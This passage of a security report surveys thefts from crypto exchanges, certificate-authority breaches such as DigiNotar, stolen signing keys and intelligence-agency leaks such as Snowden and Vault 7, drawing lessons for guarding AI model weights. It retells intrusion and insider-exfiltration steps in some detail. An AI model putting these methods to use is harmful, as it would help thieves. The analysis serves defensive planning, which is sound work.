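Adding signers would have helped little, since the website would have shown them the same false information. A second, independent way of reading the transaction before approving it could have stopped the theft. Multi-party authorisation for model weights would have the same problem if two managers had to approve every export but both relied on one screen to check what they were exporting.

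### Coinbase and the bribed support staff

Some criminals steal from an exchange's customers without taking the exchange's keys. Starting in late December 2024, criminals paid support workers outside the United States to copy customer records from the internal systems of Coinbase, the largest American exchange. The records included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but no passwords or private keys. The criminals then phoned customers, posing as Coinbase staff, and persuaded them to hand over their coins.

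Coinbase's monitoring had caught some of these workers looking at records without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them. It recognised the separate cases as one campaign only on 11 May 2025, when the criminals emailed to demand $20 million for their silence. Coinbase refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest. It notified 69,461 customers and estimated that repairs and repayments would cost $180 million to $400 million.

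In the theft of the records, both the first way in and the decisive step were insider acts. In the theft of the customers' coins, the decisive step was social engineering, because the customers themselves approved the transfers. A coder has to choose which theft to record before choosing its class. The coder should also tick the supplier box, because many of the workers worked for an outside contractor.

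The support workers had to see customer records to do their jobs, and each request probably looked ordinary on its own. An engineer who legitimately reads model weights would present a similar problem. But at Coinbase, many modestly paid support workers had access to the records, while a developer can restrict its weights to a much smaller group.

### Binance and the other thefts of 2026

*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) reports that thieves took $8.74 billion between January and the start of November 2026, compared with $2.51 billion in all of 2025. The 2025 figure is $0.9 billion lower than Chainalysis's, so the two sources evidently count different things, and comparing years is safer within one source's figures. Binance's loss on 29 October accounts for about 73% of the 2026 total. Without the largest theft in each year, the total still rises from about $1 billion to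 $2.4 billion.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an incident report in which Binance traced the attack back to June. An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that he had found through a search engine, and it contained malware. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords. By then the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

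In September someone posing as a project director at a fake company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware that Binance's protection software missed. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's withdrawals. In the first four minutes they drained 233 million units of the currency XRP from five hot wallets.

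Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attackers submitted withdrawals, and Binance's service signed them. The case is therefore a key compromise in the sense that the keys were misused, and the attackers first got in through social engineering. Donnelly points to a change in Ethereum in May 2025 that ended the rule that each payment needed its own signature. Greig quotes Binance as citing "an advanced transaction-authorisation method", so a few signatures may have released a great deal of money.

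Binance noticed the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, and began to investigate. The thieves then took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin. Binance told its customers that it lost valuable time during the attack working out how to revoke access and authorisations. Donnelly estimates that most of the money was gone in about twenty minutes. Copying a large weight file in one go takes hours, so a rehearsed procedure for cutting off access might help an AI developer even more than an exchange, provided someone notices the copying.

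Binance had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. Its defenses failed against under 2% of the attempts, but that one failure cost $6.3 billion. This illustrates RAND's warning about repeated attempts, although the 57 that Binance stopped probably varied a great deal in quality.

This account comes almost entirely from the victim, which has reason to describe its attackers as sophisticated. Outside reviewers may revise it, since Binance has hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to examine its security, according to *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026). The attribution has more independent support. *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the tracing firm TRM Labs blamed TraderTraitor with "high confidence". TraderTraitor is the North Korean group that the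 FBI had blamed for the Bybit theft. The FBI later agreed with TRM Labs, but North Korea denies the accusation.

The other large thefts of the year are less well documented. Bitget's chief executive suspected a North Korean group, and Donnelly believes Bitget's own systems signed the thief's transactions, as Binance's did. He wrote that before Binance published its report, so the comparison is provisional. A theft of about $290 million from the trading platform Drift involved fake companies and people playing roles, according to Greig, so it was at least partly social engineering.

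In April, thieves took a similar amount from KelpDAO, a service that issues tokens against customers' deposits of ether. They got its bridge to release tokens for a transfer that had never taken place. The bridge relied on one verifier, run by the company LayerZero, which found that the attackers had fed the verifier false data from servers they controlled. As at Bybit, a valid approval rested on false information, though here the approval came from software rather than human signers. Relying on a single verifier was a configuration mistake, so the case also belongs under software flaw.

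A bug alone can be enough to allow a theft when a program holds the money. Matthews recounts that in 2022 an attacker created 2 million new tokens, worth about $570 million, on a blockchain linked to Binance and got away with about $115 million. The code that checked cryptographic proofs had accepted a forged one, so the theft was an implementation failure as well as a software flaw. Some wallets, including those of the mining pool LuBian, lost coins because faulty software had given them guessable keys. None of the large thefts described here involved breaking the mathematics of a digital signature.

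| Theft | First way in | Decisive step | Through a supplier or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, 2011–2013 | Unknown | Key compromise | Unknown |
| Ronin, 2022 | Social engineering | Key compromise | No |
| Bybit, 2025 | Social engineering | Social engineering | Yes |
| Coinbase, 2025 (customer records) | Insider act | Insider act | Yes, in part |
| Binance, 2026 | Social engineering | Key compromise | No |

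### Counting thefts and counting money

A rate can't be estimated from five famous cases, and the answer from larger datasets depends on whether one counts thefts or dollars. Chainalysis recorded 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Excluding the Bybit theft, these made up 37% of the year's losses, according to the Chainalysis text carried by Asia Times. That comes to about $0.7 billion, or some $4,600 per theft. The single Bybit theft cost twice as much as all of them together.

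Thefts from companies are nearly as uneven. The three largest made up 69% of what exchanges and other services lost in 2025. The largest was more than 1,000 times the median theft, as Payment Expert (2025) reported from Chainalysis's data. The median was therefore below about $1.5 million. North Korea was responsible for 76% of the thefts from services by value, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*, but it made relatively few attacks.

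Estimates of the dollar value of a single theft can differ widely. The table in *SoK* lists the 2016 theft from the exchange Bitfinex at $623 million, while Reuters reported $72 million at the time. The price of bitcoin rose enormously in between, which probably explains most of the difference. A ranking by dollar value therefore has to use prices from the day of each theft, or old bitcoin thefts will dominate it.

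Counting incidents is more useful for someone with an ordinary wallet, who will mostly face less capable thieves. A leading AI developer is more like Bybit or Binance, because it holds something valuable enough to justify months of work by a state. Counting by the amount stolen gives the most weight to thefts from such targets, but it also makes the result depend on a handful of cases, many of them by one country's hackers, who could change their methods next year.

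The result also depends on how those cases are classified. Chainalysis found that private-key compromises at exchanges and similar services were infrequent but made up 88% of losses in the first quarter of 2025. That 88% must include the Bybit theft, because otherwise the quarter's losses would have exceeded $12 billion, several times the total for the whole year. Yet nobody stole Bybit's private keys. Its own staff used them to sign the transaction. Classifying the case as social engineering, as the table above does, therefore moves $1.46 billion, more than two-fifths of everything stolen in 2025, out of the private-key category.

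## Failures at certificate authorities and thefts of signing keys

A certificate authority (CA), like an exchange with a hot wallet, has to keep a signing key secret while using it all day. CA failures are easier to study than exchange failures because browser makers expect CAs to explain their mistakes in public, including those that harmed nobody.

### What a certificate authority signs

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs the bank's public key to set up an encrypted connection. An attacker on the line could send a different key and read everything. The bank therefore sends a certificate, a short file that links its web address to its public key and carries a CA's signature. The browser checks it in three steps:

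1. It checks the CA's signature. Usually an intermediate key made that signature, and a more closely guarded root key signed the certificate for the intermediate key.
2. It looks for the root in a list that came with the browser or the operating system.
3. It checks that the address and dates match, and that the website holds the private key belonging to the certificate.

Microsoft, Apple, Google and Mozilla decide which root certificates their products accept. Mozilla's list had 155 root certificates from 57 participants in February 2019, according to *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)* by Serrano, Hadan and Camp. To stay on the lists, CAs must pass audits and follow the Baseline Requirements, a rulebook that CAs and browser makers write together.

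Any CA on the list can ordinarily sign a certificate for any website. The bank buys its certificate from one CA, but its customers depend on all of them. An attacker needs to compromise only one CA, whereas a thief needs several keys to steal from a multi-signature wallet. If each of 57 CAs had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of signing a false certificate in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99<sup>57</sup>, or about 44%.

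An attacker with a false certificate, meaning one that the website's owner never asked for, still has to get between the user and the website, because the certificate does not divert any traffic. Getting into that position is easier for a government or an internet provider than for most criminals.

### What went wrong in 379 incidents

Serrano, Hadan and Camp, at Indiana University, searched Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, and read more than 1,300 reports. They discarded reports that did not concern a certificate authority's conduct, and those without enough evidence or agreement that the authority was at fault. They added 31 incidents from company disclosures, academic research and similar sources to the remaining 348. Apart from one case in 2001, the incidents run from 2008 to the start of 2019. One incident can involve a single certificate or a great many.

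| What went wrong | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate contents broke the rules | 146 | 38.5% |
| Faulty service for checking revoked certificates | 39 | 10.3% |
| Late, missing or misleading audit report | 25 | 6.6% |
| Repeated or predictable serial numbers | 22 | 5.8% |
| Undisclosed subordinate CA | 19 | 5.0% |
| Key too short | 18 | 4.7% |
| Possible false certificates | 18 | 4.7% |
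| Outdated hash function | 15 | 4.0% |
| CA ignored a website's record of which CAs it allows | 14 | 3.7% |
| False certificates | 12 | 3.2% |
| Someone hacked a CA or one of its partners | 11 | 2.9% |
| Other | 40 | 10.6% |

The researchers also assigned each incident a cause.

| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the CA's software | 91 | 24.0% |
| CA misread the rules or did not know them | 69 | 18.2% |
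| Business decision or testing | 52 | 13.7% |
| Human error | 37 | 9.8% |
| Faulty internal procedure | 29 | 7.7% |
| Poor checks on the applicant | 24 | 6.3% |
| Weak security controls | 15 | 4.0% |
| Other or unknown | 62 | 16.4% |

In most of these incidents, nobody broke in. Most of the CAs' bugs just produced faulty certificates, so the 24% for bugs is not comparable with Verizon's 31% for software flaws, which counts bugs that let an attacker in. A later example comes from DigiCert (2024), one of the largest CAs. An applicant can prove control of a web domain by publishing a random code in the domain's address records. DigiCert had left out the underscore that should come before the code to keep it separate from names that ordinary users of a shared domain might be able to register. DigiCert had to revoke the affected certificates even though it had reported no attack, and it gave customers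 up to 120 hours instead of the required 24 to limit disruption.

The 52 incidents that came from business decisions are more troubling. In these, the CA knowingly broke the rules or issued certificates for its own tests. Some CAs backdated certificates to evade a ban on an old hash function, and some sold certificates that let the buyer intercept other people's traffic. Honest mistakes can also be serious. In 2011 the Turkish CA TurkTrust accidentally gave two customers certificates that could sign for any website, and sixteen months later someone used one of them to forge a certificate for google.com, according to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*.

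The 2.9% share for hacking is a poor guide to a CA's chance of a break-in, because it depends on how many minor faults people find. Nine of the 11 hacks came to light in 2011, a year for which the study lists only 12 incidents. For 2017 it lists 135 incidents and no hacks. By then CAs were recording many of their certificates in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency, and anyone could use a program to check them for errors. Break-ins are harder for outsiders to see, and the CAs themselves disclosed only three of the 11 hacks, so there may well have been others.

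The short keys and outdated hash functions account for 33 incidents. These were rule violations, and the study does not count them as successful attacks on the mathematics. Attackers have, however, forged certificates by breaking the hash function MD5. According to SSLMate, its founder, Andrew Ayer, found in 2015 that the protocol of a new CA, Let's Encrypt, relied on a property that digital signatures do not have. An attacker could have used the mistake to get certificates for other people's websites. A formal security audit had missed it, but Let's Encrypt fixed it before opening. This was an implementation failure, because the signature scheme was sound but the designers had used it wrongly.

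In a follow-up, Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to December 2021, covering 597 Bugzilla reports. They classified causes using the CAs' own descriptions, so a CA could have presented a deliberate choice as a misunderstanding. The larger total doesn't necessarily mean that CAs got worse, since the tools for finding faulty certificates had improved.

Browser makers can punish a CA by removing its root, which usually ends its business with public websites. Among the CAs that SSLMate lists as losing browsers' trust, from DigiNotar in 2011 to Certinomis after its errors in 2018, only DigiNotar lost it over a break-in. CNNIC, WoSign, StartCom, Symantec and Certinomis lost it for issuing certificates improperly or, in some cases, concealing what they had done. Google announced in 2024 that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, and in 2025 it announced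 the same for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, in each case over repeated failures to follow the rules.

### DigiNotar and the key that stayed in its box

A group of Dutch notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998. It signed certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and the Dutch government. The security company Fox-IT investigated DigiNotar's collapse and published a full account, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

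1. On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran an outdated version of the program DotNetNuke with known flaws.
2. A settings file on one server contained the password for a database in the office network. The password was the account's name followed by "12345!". The firewall allowed the connection.
3. From the office network, the intruder collected scrambled passwords and disguised remote-control sessions as ordinary encrypted web traffic. One administrator's password was weak enough to guess from its scrambled form.
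4. On 1 July the intruder reached the servers that ran the CAs. They all belonged to one Windows domain, so an administrator account for the domain opened every one of them.
5. After a week of failed attempts, the intruder produced the first false certificate on 10 July. By 20 July there were at least 531, for addresses that included Google, Skype, the CIA and Mossad.
6. On 19 July a routine check, which had been out of order, found certificates with no matching customer records. DigiNotar revoked those it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem.
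7. From 4 August someone used a certificate for google.com, which DigiNotar had missed, to intercept traffic in Iran on a large scale.
8. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had displayed. Chrome had its own list of acceptable keys for Google's websites and rejected the certificate. DigiNotar revoked it the next day.

Browsers can ask a CA whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's records of those requests showed how far the interception had spread. Its server had approved the false Google certificate 654,313 times, for 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the others the investigators sampled came from services that hide a user's location. The attackers could have read these users' email and taken their passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attackers most likely planted false entries in the servers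 that translate website names into addresses. The Dutch government took over running DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, and the layout of its security zones followed good practice, although people often blame the breach on a flat network, meaning one without internal barriers. But the firewall had 156 rules, many of them exceptions that let traffic cross between segments, and the intruder used those exceptions to get through. An auditor who looked only at the network diagram might have approved the network.

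Poor records made it impossible to measure the damage. The certificate authority software kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and somebody had deleted some of the database records. The hardware security module erased its short log whenever it lost power, and DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's advice to store a copy elsewhere. The investigators never recovered 198 of the 531 certificates, and DigiNotar couldn't revoke those individually because its logs did not include their serial numbers. Until 1 September, DigiNotar approved any serial number it did not recognise, as the standard then prescribed. It then began to reject every certificate missing from its customer records.

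The locked room was much better protected than the network. To reach the CA servers and the HSM, staff had to pass several electronic doors, a hand scanner and a PIN check. Two people had to approve a customer's request for a certificate, but they did this in a separate program, and the CA server signed any request it received. Someone in control of the CA server could therefore skip the approval.

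The HSM would use a private key only after an authorised employee had inserted a smartcard and entered a PIN, but many of the keys were evidently active all the time. Six of the eight CA servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key. Keeping the keys active for this purpose meant that the smartcard and PIN no longer protected them from the intruder. The investigators could clear only one CA, which served retail payments and whose smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout.

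Nothing in the investigation indicates that the intruder copied a key out of the HSM. Some of the software for communicating with it had suspicious dates, but the files matched the manufacturer's originals. The keys seem to have stayed inside the HSM, but it still signed hundreds of false certificates because it was configured to accept requests from the server that sent them.

A hardware security module (HSM) still limits the damage, since an intruder who can't copy the key has to stop signing once the defenders cut the connection. This protection is worth less for model weights, because if an HSM guards the key that decrypts a weight file, an intruder needs only one successful request to get a permanent copy of the weights. A smartcard in a vault is practical for a backup that staff restore twice a year, but much less so for servers that load the weights every day. Those servers need some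 other limit on who can request decryption and how often.

### Comodo's resellers and DigiCert's support desk

In March 2011, three months before the break-in at DigiNotar, an attacker obtained false certificates from Comodo, a much larger CA, without getting into Comodo's own systems. Comodo let its resellers check that applicants controlled the websites they named and signed what the resellers approved, so the attacker needed only a reseller's account. According to SSLMate, the attacker compromised several resellers and obtained certificates for six addresses, including login pages at Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft. Attackers left the same Persian phrase at both companies, so one person or group may have been responsible for the two attacks.

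Comodo took this job away from its resellers, but attackers can gain similar access by deceiving an employee. On 2 April 2026 someone used the customer chat to send DigiCert's support staff a ZIP file disguised as a screenshot, according to the company's incident report as summarised by the training organisation SANS. Malware in the file infected two employees' computers. Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* reports that the security software that might have caught it was missing or only partly configured on those machines.

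The attackers wanted code-signing certificates, which identify the publisher of a program rather than the owner of a website. They used their access to the support system to steal the codes that customers use to collect these certificates. Risky Business' *DigiCert hacked with a malicious screensaver file* reported that they stole 27 certificates. DigiCert revoked 60, presumably some of them as a precaution.

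In *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026), DigiCert described the certificates as "misissued". The term is accurate, but someone sorting incidents by such labels could easily group this break-in with incidents involving spelling mistakes or missing underscores.

### Stolen keys for signing software

Windows treats a program more favourably if it carries a valid signature from a known publisher. Publishers hold their own signing keys, and most guard them less carefully than a certificate authority is supposed to.

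The best-known theft of signing keys helped the attackers behind Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Its drivers, components that run deep inside Windows, carried valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese hardware company. Soon after Realtek's certificate was revoked in July 2010, researchers found a related driver signed with a key from JMicron, another Taiwanese company. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, so some researchers suspected a physical theft, but nobody has established how the attackers got the keys. The attackers were skilled enough to use several zero-days in Stuxnet, but they evidently still found it easier to steal signing keys than to forge signatures.

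*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how common such thefts are. The researchers collected 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files and traced them to 43,286 certificates. Nearly half of the certificates came with signatures that would fail a check, typically because someone had copied them from another program. Another 8,259 certificates did not come from a trusted CA. The most dangerous were the 23,252 certificates that came from a trusted CA and appeared with signatures that Windows would have accepted. These groups add up to more than the total because they overlap.

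| How the attacker got a trusted certificate | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Stole a publisher's key or got into its signing computer | 284 |
| Applied to a CA under a real company's or person's identity | 193 |
| Applied to a CA under an invented identity | 125 |
| Not known | 22,650 |

Key theft accounts for 47% of the cases with a known method, but the method is known in under 3% of all cases, so the true share could be almost anything. Key theft may be overrepresented in the known cases because the researchers relied partly on the reasons CAs gave for revoking certificates. A company that has lost its key may be more likely to report it than a CA is to admit that an invented company fooled it. The second and third rows are social engineering attacks on the CA's own staff.

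Zhao and colleagues also count access to a publisher's signing computer as a stolen key, even if the attacker copied nothing. Whether the key was copied makes no difference to the person who installs the malware, but it matters a lot to the publisher, because it can remove an intruder from a computer but can't retrieve a copied key.

Revocation works poorly as a remedy. CAs had revoked only 17.6% of the certificates used to sign malware in this collection. A signature can also remain valid after its certificate expires, because a separate service records the time of signing and Windows accepts any signature made before the expiry. If a CA revokes a certificate only from the current date, malware signed earlier therefore keeps its valid signature. DigiCert avoided this in 2026 by backdating each revocation to the day it had issued the certificate.

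### Storm-0558 and Microsoft's forgotten key

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a private key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens for its email service. The key let the group make tokens for other people's accounts without a password or a second login check. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, published its investigation of the breach in 2024.

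Two further failures made the key far more useful than it should have been. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and should have retired it by March 2021. But Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped doing so after one replacement contributed to a large outage in 2021, with no automatic system to take over. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses, but a flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked tokens let it open company and government accounts as well.

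The US State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June, through an alert its own staff had written. The alert depended on detailed access logs, which Microsoft at the time provided only to customers on a more expensive plan. By 15 June, the attackers had taken about 60,000 of the department's emails.

| Case | First way in | Decisive step | How the attacker got signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
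| Stuxnet, 2010 | Unknown | Key compromise | Used the keys of two hardware companies |
| Comodo, 2011 | Unknown | Key compromise | Sent requests through resellers' accounts |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Software flaw | Key compromise | Controlled the servers that used the HSM |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Unknown | Key compromise, software flaw | Signed tokens with Microsoft's key |
| DigiCert, 2026 | Social engineering | Key compromise | Collected certificates with stolen codes |

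The theft of the key in the Storm-0558 breach is an inference, because Microsoft could not explain how the attackers got it. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that they had found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. In March 2024 it acknowledged that it had not found any dump containing the key. The Board reported that Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a secret quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. Theft is much more likely than broken cryptography. Attackers who could calculate private keys from public ones could presumably have attacked a current key for business accounts instead of relying on an old consumer key and a bug.

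## Losses at intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies have most of the protections that an AI company might consider for its weights. They investigate people before giving them access, try to limit each employee to the secrets the job requires, and keep their most sensitive networks off the internet. Their main opponents are the spy services of other states, which a leading AI developer also has reason to fear. The agencies still lose secrets, and official investigators have examined several of the losses in detail.

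A security clearance is permission, granted after a background investigation, to see secrets up to a certain level. A compartment limits a particular set of secrets to named people, so a clearance alone is not enough to see them. An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so an outsider needs a person or device inside to reach it.

### John Walker and the naval cipher keys

Around the end of 1967, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist with money troubles, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell cipher keys. The Navy encrypted its radio messages with machines whose settings changed daily, and Walker had access to the printed lists of settings. Anyone with the right list and a copy of the machine could read the messages without breaking the cipher.

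Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 but kept spying through a friend he had recruited, who still had access. He later brought in his brother and his son. The FBI caught him in 1985, after a tip from his former wife.

Changing the keys every day helped because each list opened only the messages of its own period. Walker had to keep copying and delivering new lists for almost twenty years, and every delivery was a chance to catch him, whereas a thief needs to copy model weights only once.

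### The 209 Americans in the PERSEREC database

The Department of Defense responded to the Walker case by founding PERSEREC, a research centre on personnel security. The centre's report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) examines 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, and groups them by the year they began.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
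|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Passed information on | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Held no clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Received no payment, where known | 35% | 60% | 68% |

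Across all three periods, 58% of those whose route is known volunteered, so an employer who watches only for approaches by foreign recruiters would miss more than half of these cases. Friends or family drew in about two-fifths of the people recruited since 1990, and a foreign intelligence service recruited the rest.

About a quarter of the 209 people in Herbig's database failed to pass anything on before the authorities stopped them. Of those who succeeded, three-quarters spied for at least a year and 36% for five years or more. Herbig calls the decline in long spying careers heartening, but it may be partly an illusion, because someone who began in 2008 and is still undetected would not be in the database. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer, began working for Cuba in 1983, and her case became public only in 2013. She had recruited Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's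 leading analyst on Cuba and spied for Cuba for 17 years.

Money is still the most common motive, but divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States, are now almost as common. Disgruntlement was the main motive for 15% of the latest group. After 1979, no one's main motive was blackmail or other coercion. Checking for debts and unexplained wealth is worthwhile, but it would probably miss someone who spies out of conviction or resentment, especially since most recent offenders were never paid.

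Sixty-two of the 209 had no clearance when they began. A third of these relied on an accomplice who had access, and a quarter passed on unclassified information. The share without a clearance has risen, partly because the recent data cover a wider range of offences, including breaches of export controls and work as an unregistered foreign agent.

Some spies stole secrets by memorising them. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who worked for Cuba for 30 years, memorised information or made notes and only occasionally took a classified document home. Nobody can memorise a file of model weights, but someone could memorise a password or the idea behind a training method.

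### Edward Snowden and the administrators

Edward Snowden worked for a contractor as a systems administrator at the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists classified documents about the agency's surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) puts the number of documents he removed at more than 1.5 million. The committee was hostile to Snowden and interviewed neither him nor his co-workers, so its judgements of his character deserve caution, but its account of how he collected the files draws on the NSA's technical findings.

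1. In July 2012 he began downloading files in bulk with two ordinary programs, wget and DownThemAll, which the NSA kept on its network for administrators. He wrote short scripts to collect numbered web pages automatically.
2. He used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives and copied what interested him.
3. He persuaded several colleagues to let him use their credentials, which opened material that his own account could not reach.

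None of this took advanced skill. A fellow administrator once noticed that Snowden's network drive was unusually full and asked why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job, and the matter apparently ended there.

Vetting had also produced a warning about Snowden, but the NSA missed it. He had previously worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), where his supervisors had repeatedly reprimanded him. The NSA checked a shared clearance database before a new entry about him appeared there. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of that entry, yet he went on to work at NSA sites. Investigators did not speak to his CIA supervisors during a routine reinvestigation in 2011. In 2012 he passed a lie-detector test on the second attempt.

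After the leak the NSA drew up 40 security measures, and by June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven that concerned privileged users, the people with more power over a system than ordinary work requires. In August 2016 the auditors reported that the NSA had effectively carried out two, partly carried out two more, and fallen short on three:

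- It had not fully introduced technology to monitor what privileged users did.
- It had not reduced the number of privileged users.
- It had not reduced the number of people allowed to move data on removable media.

The NSA could not show that it had reduced the number of privileged users or people allowed to use removable media, because it did not know how many it had started with. It no longer had the spreadsheet listing its privileged users, and the list of people allowed to use removable media had become corrupted before the leak. The agency made staff reapply for these powers, treated the result as a reduction, and then let the numbers rise. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

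The NSA replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency and that its layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk. That may be true, but nobody could verify it from the agency's records. A developer that wants fewer people to have access to its weights should first make a reliable list of who has it now.

### Vault 7 and the missing logs

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing descriptions of the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Someone had taken the material the previous spring, and the agency learned of the loss from the publication. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called it the largest data loss in the agency's history and described security on the development network as "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented, there were no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed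 available to users indefinitely.

The CIA network had nevertheless passed the agency's own certification and met every requirement that then applied to it. The CIA protected its main office network much better, but largely left the security of specialised systems to the teams that ran them. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake if it guards its email closely but lets researchers manage their own computing clusters.

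The CIA task force could say only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because nobody had monitored what users did. That range runs from about a ninth of the size of Kimi K3's weights to nearly 22 times their size. The task force added that if a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have a folder called Gold, which held the finished versions of the tools. WikiLeaks had published older versions even though Gold held newer, more usable ones. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network and, at several terabytes, harder to export. This is evidence that access limits and size can protect a file, although it is unclear which mattered more here.

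ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security* reports that lawyers for Joshua Schulte, the former CIA programmer accused of the theft, argued that hundreds of people might have had the same access. Poor controls made the theft easier and also gave the defence an argument, since shared passwords make it harder to prove who did what. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022.

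### The personnel office and the airman

In 2014 attackers used a contractor's credentials to log in to the network of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which kept the records of the US government's background investigations. They took records on about 21.5 million people, along with some 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. US officials suspected China. A House committee later concluded that OPM could have prevented or limited the theft if it had promptly introduced required controls, such as a second login step.

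Applicants for a security clearance have to disclose their debts, foreign contacts and past drug use, so the stolen files could have helped a foreign service decide whom to approach and how. An AI company that vets its staff as thoroughly will collect similar files and will have to guard them too.

Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, had a top-secret clearance at about age 20. From 2022 he shared classified reports with acquaintances in an online chat group. In early 2023 he began posting photographs of documents, which spread to other websites. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

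In September 2022, Teixeira's colleagues saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. They warned him again the following month, and in January 2023 someone saw him reading material unrelated to his work. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had not fully reported what they knew, some deliberately. As with Snowden, someone noticed warning signs before any automatic system raised an alarm, and the organisation did too little in response.

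### Peter Williams and eight valuable files

The closest parallel for an AI developer is a theft from a private company. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds flaws in phones, browsers and other software, and writes programs called exploits that use those flaws to break in. It sells them only to the US government and selected allies. Trenchant's general manager, Peter Williams, stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits and sold them to a Russian broker. The thefts took place from 2022 to 2025, according to The Record.

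Williams was not an obvious risk. According to Lawfare, he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, then joined one of the two companies that became Trenchant and rose to run it. He must have passed vetting at the agency, and his employers had known him for years.

The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes several written contracts in which the broker promised to pay Williams for each delivery and for technical support afterwards. He sent the files through encrypted channels, took his pay in cryptocurrency, and spent it on property, watches, jewellery and holidays. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison.

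*Former L3Harris Trenchant boss jailed for selling hacking tools to Russian broker* identifies the buyer as Operation Zero, which claims to resell its tools only to the Russian government and Russian companies. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury sanctioned the broker on the day of the sentencing.

According to court papers that TechCrunch reported on in 2025, Trenchant kept its exploits on a secure internal network that required a second login step and was open only to staff who needed them. Williams had the highest level of access to that network and could see its activity logs. He copied the exploits to a portable drive at the company's offices in Sydney and Washington. When Trenchant learned in late 2024 that a broker had one of its products, it put Williams in charge of the investigation.

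Trenchant reportedly divided exploit development among separate teams. That would have kept programmers from seeing other teams' work, but it did not protect against a manager above all the teams. A general manager needs to know which products exist and how they sell, but needs the working files much less often. The equivalent at an AI company would be an executive who can download the weights because of seniority, although the job never requires it.

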